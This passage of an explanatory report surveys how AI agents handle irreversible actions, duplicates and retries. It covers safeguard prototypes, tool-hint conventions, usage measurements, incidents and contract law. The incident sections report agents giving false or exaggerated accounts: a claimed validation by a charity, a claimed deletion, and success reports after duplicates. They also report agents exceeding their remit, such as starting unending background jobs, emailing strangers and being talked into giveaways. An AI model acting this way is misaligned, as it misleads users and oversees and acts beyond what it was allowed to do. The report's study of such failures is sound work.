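A separate trial used a working mail connection and a task that failed after the agent had asked to send an email. There were five causes of failure, with 100 trials each:

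- A tool failed.
- A tool timed out.
- The agent had relied on outdated information.
- A final check rejected the task.
- The agent had explored several plans at once, and the email belonged to one it abandoned.

None of these 500 emails should have gone out.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Provisional actions that the software later confirms or cancels | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
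| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |
| Compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

With compensation, the email goes out as soon as the agent requests it, and cancelling the rest of the task cannot retrieve it. Every email leaked in four of the five groups. In the fifth, the final check rejected the task before the email went out.

Checkpoint replay leaked emails after tool failures and timeouts. Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier point in its work but doesn't unsend any emails sent since then, and the agent sends them again when it repeats those steps. This is why checkpoint replay did so much worse than Atomix here, even though the two tied on completing tasks. A log with a saved result for every action would at least let the agent skip emails recorded as sent.

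In another 500 trials the email was valid, and every method delivered it every time, so Atomix did not avoid leaks by blocking every email. Two alternatives also leaked none, but Mohammadi and colleagues argue that Atomix takes less work to set up, at about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 50 for provisional actions and 30 for locks with rollback.

Holding actions back does not help if a task has two irreversible steps and only one of them succeeds. For example, Atomix might release an email announcing a payment, and the payment might then fail permanently. Atomix records which effects occurred and which did not, but preventing this outcome would require both services to support a joint commit, which ordinary email does not.

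### Checking the whole task before release

Atomix decides when a task may commit but doesn't check whether the task makes sense. In one test it committed all 22 invalid tasks. After the researchers added a check of the tasks' content, it committed none. Cordon has such a check built in. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the user's files, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and tracks which information each action used. Before releasing anything, it compares the complete set of changes and messages with the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the company's rules.

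An agent investigating an outage might read a log that contains a password-like key, summarize the log and post the summary to a team channel. Each step looks routine, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon can connect the message to the log because it records the summary's source.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows designed to go wrong in this way. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defenses, such as output filters and checks on single tool calls, stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed both the workflows and the adapted defenses, so the result shows that whole-task checks can catch such cases, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

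Cordon did not noticeably reduce success on harmless tasks. It completed 90% of a set of customer-service tasks, compared with 87.5% for the plain agent, and both completed every task in a command-line set. Cordon also undid failed file changes well enough for work to resume in all 15 trials. Work could not resume in any of them after a standard Git restore, because it left newly created files behind.

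One group of workflows tested a limit on total deletions. A cleanup command stayed within a folder where the agent was allowed to work but tried to delete more files than the policy permitted. Cordon counted the pending deletions and discarded them all. The same approach could catch a commitment chain. If the outbox held all three reservations in the roof example, a check could add up the cancellation fees before any contractor received a request. Payments waiting in the outbox should also count as spent, as uncertain payments did in Zhu and Wang's accounts.

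However, an agent often needs the reply to one action before it can choose the next. For example, it can't tell which contractor is free until it sends the requests. Atomix solves this problem by running reservations immediately, but this creates the cancellation fees that the user wanted to limit. Neither prototype's trials covered obligations that build up this way.

### Choosing the next step when the outcome is unknown

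Software with a log and a list of compensations still has to decide what to do after a timeout. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for this decision. The controller starts with a list of everything that might have happened and removes the possibilities that each new reply rules out. It can then check, wait, send a request, cancel an earlier step or hand the task to a person. It blocks any action that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any remaining possibility, however unlikely. It certifies the task as complete only if the task is complete in all of them.

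In a test of 37 simulated cases, four methods of choosing among the allowed actions, ranging from fixed rules to a planner that looked up to six steps ahead, each certified 28 completions. The planner spent less on simulated fees than one set of rules (188 units against 192), but took 9.5 seconds of total computation, compared with 0.14 for those rules. In one of the remaining cases, the required effect had occurred, but the service offered no way to confirm it, so the controller rightly left the case unresolved.

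Two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, completed far more cases with the planner's advice. Each handled 29 cases with and without it. With only the evidence, the models completed 9 of 58 runs. When the planner also recommended a next action, they completed 30, including the 9 cases they had completed without advice. The same safety check ran in both conditions, and it blocked 123 unsafe proposals with the advice and 317 without it.

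Zhu, Chen and colleagues did not test advice from the simpler rules, which might have helped as much. They also drew the test cases from families they had used while developing the planner. More importantly, they gave the controller a complete list of possible outcomes and delays, including those of future retries. Real services rarely publish such a list. If it omitted an outcome, such as a late commit, the controller could approve a duplicate.

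### If a developer describes a tool wrongly

These prototypes depend on correct information about each tool. In Atomix's email trial, classifying email as reversible caused 300 leaks in 500 trials, because the software no longer held back the messages. Mohammadi and colleagues tested other mistakes in groups of 200 trials. Omitting some of the resources a tool affects led to 66 conflicting changes. Omitting a compensation left 35 effects in place, although Atomix raised an alert.

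Listing too many resources was one of the safer mistakes, as it caused no violations and only made tasks wait for each other more often. A cautious developer could therefore classify every unfamiliar tool as irreversible until someone has tested it, but the agent would then receive a "queued" reply instead of the result it may need. RAC's default is riskier because it treats a tool with no known compensation as harmless.

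Correct descriptions do not help if the agent can bypass the adapter. An agent with command-line access might send an email from there instead of through the email tool, and Atomix would not detect it. Cordon prevents this for the commands it controls by running them in a restricted environment that blocks network access by default.

### What other people and the agent see in the meantime

By the time Atomix cancels a reservation, the hotel may already have turned away another guest. Atomix can stop its own agents from relying on a reservation that is not yet final, but it cannot control what the hotel does. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this as a limitation of working with ordinary services. A service could avoid the problem by offering provisional reservations that expire unless the customer confirms them, so that both sides know the reservation is not yet final.

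Holding an email creates the opposite problem, because the agent may believe the email has been sent when it hasn't. An agent that reads "queued" might tell the user that the traveller has received a confirmation. It might also look in the Sent folder, find nothing and send a second email. Atomix reports the final outcome to the agent, but this helps only if the agent waits for it before writing its own report. None of the trials measured how agents interpret a held action. The reply to the agent could state that nobody has received the email and that the agent should not send it again.

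### Tests by outsiders

The evidence for these systems comes mostly from the people who built them. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of all the methods they compared with Atomix, instead of testing finished products, and chose fault rates to stress the software. The few outside tests have been small. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM before they could run it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues ran the demonstration supplied with Atomix. It completed the chosen plan and cleanly abandoned an unfinished one, but it did not test the published success rates.

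### When approval becomes routine

A person who must approve every held action may stop reading the requests. Holding back a whole task can reduce that burden because the reviewer sees one complete plan instead of separate steps. It does not ensure a careful decision, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests when the screen showed the combined consequence.

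Cordon's trial produced 45 approval requests in 45 workflows when set to approve everything, and the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. But every workflow was designed to be risky, and the answers followed fixed policies, so the trial doesn't show how many requests people would get in an ordinary working day or how carefully they would read them.

Each approval in Cordon covers one action, one recipient and a limited time, so approving an email today cannot release a different one tomorrow. Chen and colleagues suggest letting future versions reuse approvals. That would reduce interruptions, but a single approval could then release a series of emails or orders.

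## Evidence from deployed tools and reported incidents

Evidence from real use is much more limited than evidence from experiments. Researchers have counted the labels that developers attach to their tools, Anthropic has classified almost a million tool calls, and several teams have described what their agents did in offices and email inboxes. None of this work shows how often agents duplicate actions.

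### What a tool's hints tell an agent

In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the harness that connects to it. A server can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

| Hint | What it tells the client | Default if it is missing | What a client might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Whether the tool leaves everything unchanged | It makes changes | Skip the confirmation for a read-only tool |
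| Destructive | Whether its changes can destroy something, instead of only adding | It can destroy | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | It is unsafe to repeat | Retry after a failure if repeats are safe |
| Open-world | Whether the tool deals with outside parties | It does | Treat its output with suspicion |

Because the defaults are cautious, a missing hint should cause only inconvenience, such as an unnecessary confirmation. A false hint can do more harm. If a server wrongly marks its email tool as idempotent and the harness relies on that hint to retry after a lost reply, the recipient can get the same email twice. Clients also vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

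The hints are only advisory because a server can declare anything, such as marking a tool read-only and then using it to delete files. The protocol therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. The Model Context Protocol reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The designers settled on calling every flag a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

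Even accurate hints leave out much of how a tool behaves. Sending an email or booking a room only adds something, so a developer could reasonably mark both tools as non-destructive. A client that warns users only about destructive tools would then give no warning for either. Similarly, the idempotent hint is a single true-or-false value, so it can't describe a payment tool that is safe to repeat only with an idempotency key.

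Trofimov and Novikov worked out what software would need from a tool to prevent eight kinds of failure. Their list includes a way to look up an uncertain outcome, a declared method of compensation and a way to hold back an effect until the task is settled. For example, an agent that can't look up whether a payment went through may try to reverse it and refund money the customer never paid. The standard hints can't fully express any of the listed capabilities.

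### How many tools carry the hints

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the official registry that run on the user's own computer, and tried to start each one once. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no hints. Developers had added hints to either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked hints, so studies of popular tools overstate how common hints are.

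A tool with hints may have only some of the four, so at most 41.2% of the tools in the random sample had a hint indicating whether they are safe to repeat.

Other counts differ widely. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers, which run on the provider's computers, and found that the annotation fields were widely used. The three studies examined different sets of tools, so they don't show whether annotations are becoming more common.

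Counting hints also doesn't show whether they are correct. Afsar called no tool that had side effects, which was sensible because calling an unknown email tool twice might send two real emails. Checking the idempotent hint would require using test accounts to compare one call with two, as described earlier. The sample may also underrepresent the tools that matter most here. Another 53 of the 400 servers needed credentials that Afsar did not supply, and tools that charge cards or send email usually need them.

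*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, a related problem. It advises clients not to trust a tool's description by default and to ask for confirmation before a tool changes anything important.

### Which services accept idempotency keys

The clearest evidence on idempotency keys comes from payment companies such as Stripe and Chargebee, which both accept keys but keep them for very different periods. The evidence on email is indirect. In Li's simulation, the email tool follows published documentation and accepts no key under the standard contract.

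Comparable evidence is missing for calendar and signature services. A team that uses them should read each service's documentation and then run the repeat test described earlier through the agent's own tool. The test is needed because a service may accept idempotency keys while the server between it and the agent has no field for a key, or drops the key before forwarding the request.

### What Anthropic measured

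Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Claude classified each call from its context. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Around 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% figure is probably too high.

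Anthropic sampled calls rather than runs, so the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Almost half of the calls concerned software engineering, where an agent may edit files a hundred times in one run. That agent counts a hundred times as much as one that makes a single call to send an email. Even at 0.8%, a run of 100 calls would contain 0.8 irreversible actions on average if they were spread evenly. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. Anthropic cannot tell, for example, whether the financial trades took place.

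Whether an action can be reversed is also independent of whether it is safe to repeat, so the 0.8% does not measure how many actions could produce duplicates or how many did.

Accumulated effects are even harder to find in this data, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session. One group of calls sent automatic meeting reminders and had an average risk score of 1.7 out of 10. That score is reasonable for a single reminder, but the average can't show whether anyone got the same reminder five times.

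Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. That suits code, which a user can inspect and revert, but interrupting an agent helps much less after it has emailed a customer.

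The share of irreversible actions across all agents could be higher now than in Anthropic's sample, which ends in early 2026, because agents that shop for consumers have spread since then. Meta released one called Muse in September 2026. According to PPC Land, it pays with a card generated for each transaction and asks the user before it sends an email or spends money.

### Discounts and promises in an office shop

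In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The safety-testing company Andon Labs helped set up the shop. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to mislead Claudius.

Anthropic reports that in the first phase, customers talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to negotiate down prices Claudius had already quoted. It also gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end the codes but was offering them again within days.

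Claudius had the authority to set prices, and a single discount would hardly have mattered, but the concessions accumulated and the shop lost money. The steepest fall in its balance came from a separate pricing mistake. Claudius had bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than they cost, because it quoted prices without looking anything up. The messages and the balance are on record, but Anthropic's explanation that training to be helpful made the model too eager to please is an inference.

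In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. The shop began to make money, possibly despite Cash's management. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. A cap on discounts alone would not have caught these concessions, which had moved into other categories. Anthropic gives only relative changes, so the total cost of the concessions is unclear.

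Both agents also nearly made a contract that US law forbids. An employee asked to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, and Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. If the market price was higher in January, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it was lower, the employee would pay the shop. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating an hourly wage with an employee who had reported shoplifting, but stopped when a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

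Each of these was a single bad commitment rather than a chain, but they matter here because the agents made them in conversation. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase, but that check did not cover what the agents promised in chat.

Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test the shop. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's account, reports that nearly 70 journalists took part. They twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, and the shop ended more than 1,000 dollars in the red. This shows what determined people can get an agent to do, though ordinary customers would probably try less hard.

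### Three hundred emails and one thank-you note

AI Village is a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage in which agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and email accounts. It began with four agents running two hours a day and has grown to 27 running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Counting tool calls would have overstated the number of people affected roughly tenfold.

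The claims in the agents' emails became more exaggerated over time. The agents had built a tool that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned it down in two replies, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined the tool and also "validated" it. Over dozens of emails, this became a claim that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the claim of validation in its notes when it repeated the claim.

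The record includes the emails and notes but not the reason for the exaggeration. AI Village found no stated intention to deceive in the models' reasoning. Idempotency keys would not have helped, because each email was a separate message with its own text. It is unclear from the account whether anyone received the same email twice.

The record of a later email from the project is much more precise. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to perform random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language. Willison (2025) reconstructed the sequence from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Three sessions ended before the agent could send the email, the first after it had typed the address, the second after the subject, and the third after the body. Each time, the agent noted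 that the email was still unsent. In the fourth session, it clicked "Send" and confirmed that the number of emails in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

The agent handled the interruptions well. Because of its notes, it didn't assume the email had gone out, and the count served as a read-back. But no session was interrupted after the click, so the log doesn't show what the agent would have done if the outcome had been truly uncertain.

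Pike received only one email, but he did not want it and was furious. Emails were also accumulating across the project, because the agent had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning and was looking for a fourth. Willison objects to the decision to let agents email strangers without human review. AI Village then told its agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and its co-creator Adam Binksmith acknowledged that the project should probably have done so earlier.

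### Loops that researchers started

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on their own virtual machines, with email, a chat server and long-term memory. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail.

One apparent incident shows how easily people can misread a repeated action. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to cause a real loop in four ways:

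- They asked an agent to watch its files until nothing changed. It checked for about three minutes and stopped.
- They asked it to keep writing the time into a file and to monitor that file. It started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete.
- They asked two agents to compare notes. One mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but the exchange ended after about six minutes.
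- They told two agents to answer each other's messages with a follow-up question. The conversation lasted at least nine days, and one agent also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The nine-day conversation kept growing because each reply followed the researchers' instructions and nobody had set an end point. It used only about 60,000 tokens, less than half the average for one Codex CLI run in Li's experiment. The background programs are more worrying because the agent turned a brief request into a permanent change to its owner's server.

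In another case, a researcher who did not own the agents asked two of them to remember every conversation, and each kept a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes. No single email would have caused a failure, but she sent more than ten, until the owner confirmed that the mail server could no longer handle the load. The agents had not warned him.

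Shapira and colleagues also found that scheduled tasks often failed to start because of software bugs. An agent in that setup could promise a reminder, schedule it correctly and still not deliver it.

### Seventy-two eggs and six emails

In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith reported that his shopping agent had ordered him 72 eggs. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a screenshot in which the agent says it put four cartons of 18 eggs in a cart, which Smith then checked out. When Smith asked why, the agent first said it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the egg line in a photo of his shopping list, but Smith replied that the list had no such line.

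This looks like a mistake that a quick review of the cart could have caught. The four cartons might be the result of a repeated request, but nothing published supports that. The store's log could settle the question, because one request for four cartons would look different from four requests for one. The agent's explanation doesn't help, because the agent withdrew it as soon as Smith objected.

The blog AI Weirdness describes six emails sent by an AI agent within a minute, but doesn't mention whether they were identical. Identical emails would suggest a retry or a loop, while different ones would suggest that the agent kept finding new things to write. A recipient usually can't see which of these happened on the sender's side.

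### Why incident reports give no rate

None of these accounts documents an action that was intended once but took effect twice. This is weak evidence that duplicates are rare, because they are more likely to appear in bug trackers and companies' internal reviews of failures than in news stories and research blogs.

Incident reports also can't establish a failure rate, because they don't include the total number of runs. The same handful of cases could come from a thousand runs or a billion. The reported cases were also selected unevenly. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures were possible, not to estimate how often they occur. The egg incident made the news because it was funny, and the email to Pike did because he is famous and was angry in public.

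Most duplicates would not attract such attention. The agent is unlikely to mention one, because agents in Li's experiment usually reported the task as complete after causing a duplicate. Someone who receives the same email twice will probably delete the second copy. A customer who is charged twice may complain to the shop, which refunds the money and records a billing error without connecting it to an agent. If the network delivers one request twice, even the agent's log will contain only one successful call.

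People usually find such errors only by checking the service itself. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent claimed to have deleted a confidential email, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The agent had reset only its local mail program. Accumulated effects are even harder to notice, because no single action looks wrong and nobody may add up the total until a bill arrives.

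Companies that run agents could measure how often runs leave extra effects or open obligations. They could draw a random sample of finished runs and compare the records of the mail, payment and booking services with what each user had asked for. Payment services could also publish how often they receive the same idempotency key more than once, which would show how common repeated requests are, including those where the key prevented a duplicate payment.

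## When an agent's actions bind its user in law

In most of the United States, laws passed long before language models existed allow a program to commit its user to a contract that no human has read. The law is much less clear about when a user must honor an order that an agent placed by mistake. The answer varies by country and often depends on what the other party knew.

### Contracts that nobody reads

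US states take most of their rules on electronic contracts from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote it as a model text, which has no force until a legislature enacts it. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or answer a message without human review.

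Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". One can also form a contract with a person, such as a shopper who clicks "agree" on a website. The drafters explain in their comments that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A user therefore can't escape a contract just because no human intended that particular order. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance, and what the terms are.

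The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, covers interstate and foreign commerce, including New York's. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines when an action is attributable. The Uniform Act's drafters treat the program as its user's tool. In their example, a computer orders goods when stock runs low, and the purchase order counts as the computer owner's.

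The drafters assumed that such programs could act only within preset instructions. They added that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

### The 2024 model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The model law explicitly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. A newer model law is meant to help Commonwealth countries do so, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

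Article 7 determines whose action it was. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, the procedure applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) lists factors that can identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Other law determines whether that person owes anything.

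Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a way to disown an action. The other party can't rely on it if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If an agent orders 4,000 chairs for a restaurant with 40 seats, a seller who knows the restaurant should suspect an error, so the owner could probably disown the order. If the agent orders 50 chairs instead of 40, the seller has no reason for suspicion and can hold the owner to the order, even if it surprises the owner.

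### Limits that the other party never saw

A user may give an agent a spending limit, but the seller usually doesn't see it. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with this problem. Actual authority is what the principal, the person represented, has allowed the representative to do. Apparent authority is what the principal's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe the representative may do.

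*The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this US doctrine to customer-service chatbots. For example, a company might put a sales agent on its website, present it as able to agree on prices, and privately cap discounts at 10%. A customer who accepts a 15% discount has a good argument that the company must honor it. The argument would be much weaker for a 95% discount, because few people would reasonably believe the company had allowed it.

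The doctrine developed for human representatives, so it applies to software only by analogy. *Artificial Acceptance*, by the UK law firm Cripps, argues that an AI system can't be an agent in the legal sense because it has no legal identity. It treats the system as an instrument and concludes that the user is bound by the terms the system accepts. Under either approach, a limit the user sets privately has little force against outsiders. For instance, the roof owner's limit on total cancellation fees would probably not defeat a claim by a contractor who had never heard of it. The agent could state in its emails that any reservation with a fee needs the owner's confirmation, which would make it harder for contractors to claim that they relied on the agent alone.

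### When someone relies on what an agent wrote

A promise can sometimes bind its maker without a contract. Under the US doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise if its maker should have expected the other person to act on it, the other person did so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. English law is narrower and generally allows reliance on a promise only as a defense, not as the basis of a new claim.

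False information can also create liability, as it did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The reply linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, and Air Canada refused the refund.

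The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

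The *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decision is weak authority for disputes about AI agents. In a paper titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot gave information but placed no orders, and the tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot's promise forms a contract. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared company might do better.

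### How emails, a call and an order add up

Suppose a café owner in a US state that has adopted the Uniform Act asks an agent to buy a trial delivery of coffee for up to 600 dollars. A roaster offers 40 kilos a month at 15 dollars a kilo to customers who sign up for six months. The agent takes the following steps:

| Step | What the roaster could argue | What the owner could answer |
|---|---|---|
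| The agent emails, "The monthly plan works for us. Please keep that quantity available." | This accepted a six-month offer, and the roaster turned away another buyer because of it | The parties were still negotiating |
| The agent schedules a call titled "Delivery dates, March to August" | Both sides understood that the deal covered six months | An invitation to talk is not a promise to buy |
| The agent signs an order for 40 kilos "under the plan agreed by email" | The order confirms the plan and is its first delivery | The order covers one delivery for 600 dollars |

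The scheduled call probably creates no duty to buy anything, but it makes the roaster's reading of the emails more plausible. The signed order is within the owner's budget, but because it refers to the emails, it may be tied to a plan worth 3,600 dollars. If the owner pulled out, the roaster would normally claim its losses, such as a lower resale price, rather than the full price of coffee it never delivered.

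Most states require a signed record for sales of goods of 500 dollars or more, and an email can meet that requirement. Under the Uniform Act, a name at the end of an email counts as a signature if the person meant it as one. The drafters' examples of electronic records attributable to a person include a purchase order that the person's computer issues in their name.

US courts can also interpret a new agreement by looking at the parties' course of dealing, which is the pattern of their earlier transactions with each other. According to the drafters' comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a course of dealing can also help to show who sent a message. If the owner had already paid, without objecting, for three orders placed by the same agent, the owner would find it hard to deny responsibility for the fourth. Paying for the March and April deliveries would similarly suggest that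 the owner had accepted the six-month plan.

Once a contract exists, the owner usually can't cancel it without the roaster's agreement. Similarly, in Wei and colleagues' experiments, only the requester or someone they had named could release the assistant.

### When a duplicate order is a second contract

A duplicate payment is legally simpler than a duplicate order. If an agent pays one invoice twice, no contract entitles the supplier to the second payment, so the user can usually claim the money back. If an agent sends the same order twice, the seller may have accepted both and shipped the goods twice. Whether the second order binds the user depends first on whether a reasonable seller would have understood it as a new order. An identical order looks like a copy if it has the same order number, but like a new purchase if it has a new one, especially from a customer who orders often.

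The buyer can usually withdraw the second order until the seller accepts it. After that, section 10 of the Uniform Act provides three rules for changes and errors in transmission. One state's version is *Effect of change or error* in the West Virginia Code. The table shows how these rules might apply to duplicates, based on their text rather than on court decisions.

| What happened | Rule | What the buyer could argue |
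|---|---|---|
| A person accidentally orders twice from an automated shop that offers no chance to correct the error | Error by an individual | The buyer can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods unused |
| The buyer's agent repeats an order number, and the seller fails to run a duplicate check that both had agreed to use | Agreed security procedure | The buyer followed the procedure, and the seller would have caught the copy by doing the same |
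| The buyer's agent places the order again under a new number | General law of mistake | The seller had reason to know that the second order was a mistake |

The first rule protects people who deal with someone else's electronic agent, not people whose own agent makes the mistake. The drafters explicitly classify an electronic agent's error as a system error, which falls under one of the other two rules.

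The second rule could give idempotency keys a legal function. Under the Act, a security procedure can use codes or identifying numbers to detect errors in a record. If a buyer and a seller agree that the seller will reject any repeated key, a seller who ships twice under one key may be unable to enforce the second order. A court might not treat a redelivered order as an "error in an electronic record", so the contract should state what happens to duplicates.

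The third rule leads to the general law of mistake. The drafters refer to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of US contract law that courts often follow. It lets a party cancel a contract based on a serious mistake if the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A party who bears the risk of the mistake cannot cancel on this ground, and that includes someone who knows that their information is incomplete but goes ahead. An agent that resends an order after a timeout is in a similar position, because a timeout does not show whether the first order succeeded. A seller could therefore argue that the user took the risk of a duplicate.

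Under UNCITRAL's optional article 8, the buyer would have to show that the duplicate order was not reasonably foreseeable. That may become harder as more users learn that agents sometimes repeat orders. UNCITRAL lists information about a system's design and operation as possibly relevant to what its user should have expected.

In all these cases, the buyer should report the duplicate quickly. But the agents in Li's experiment usually reported success after causing a duplicate, so the user might not find out until two deliveries arrive.

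### A trade at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to undo an automated contract for mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. The dispute arose as follows:

1. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped creating new orders, and the supply of offers on the exchange dwindled.
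2. The exchange's software wrongly concluded that two customers might be unable to repay their loans of ether, a cryptocurrency. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.
3. B2C2's software had a preset price for times when it had too little market data, and it was offering ether at about 10 bitcoin each. The market rate was about 0.04.
4. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin.
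5. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Four of the five judges ruled that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. Before cancelling a contract because of one side's mistake, a court has to consider what the other side knew, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore examined what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades occurred. He had chosen the preset price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had not foreseen this kind of mistake or set out to exploit it.

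The majority also distinguished a mistake about a contract's terms from a mistaken assumption about the circumstances. The customers' mistake was of the second kind, because they had assumed that the exchange would work properly. This distinction could hurt a buyer whose agent reorders after wrongly classifying the first order as failed. The second order has the intended terms, and the only mistake is about whether the first order went through. The majority left open whether equity, a more flexible branch of the law, could help with mistakes of this kind.

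Judge Mance dissented, arguing that any human would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. *Algorithmic Contracts* summarizes his test as whether a fundamental error would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. The two approaches could give different results if a seller's software accepted two identical orders for a wedding cake within a minute. If its programmers had never thought about duplicates, the majority's approach would probably favor the seller, while Mance's test would favor the buyer.

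The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, and its developer and user may never have considered the order in question. The case therefore does not establish whose knowledge would count if a seller used such an agent.

### A 2026 ruling on a shopping assistant

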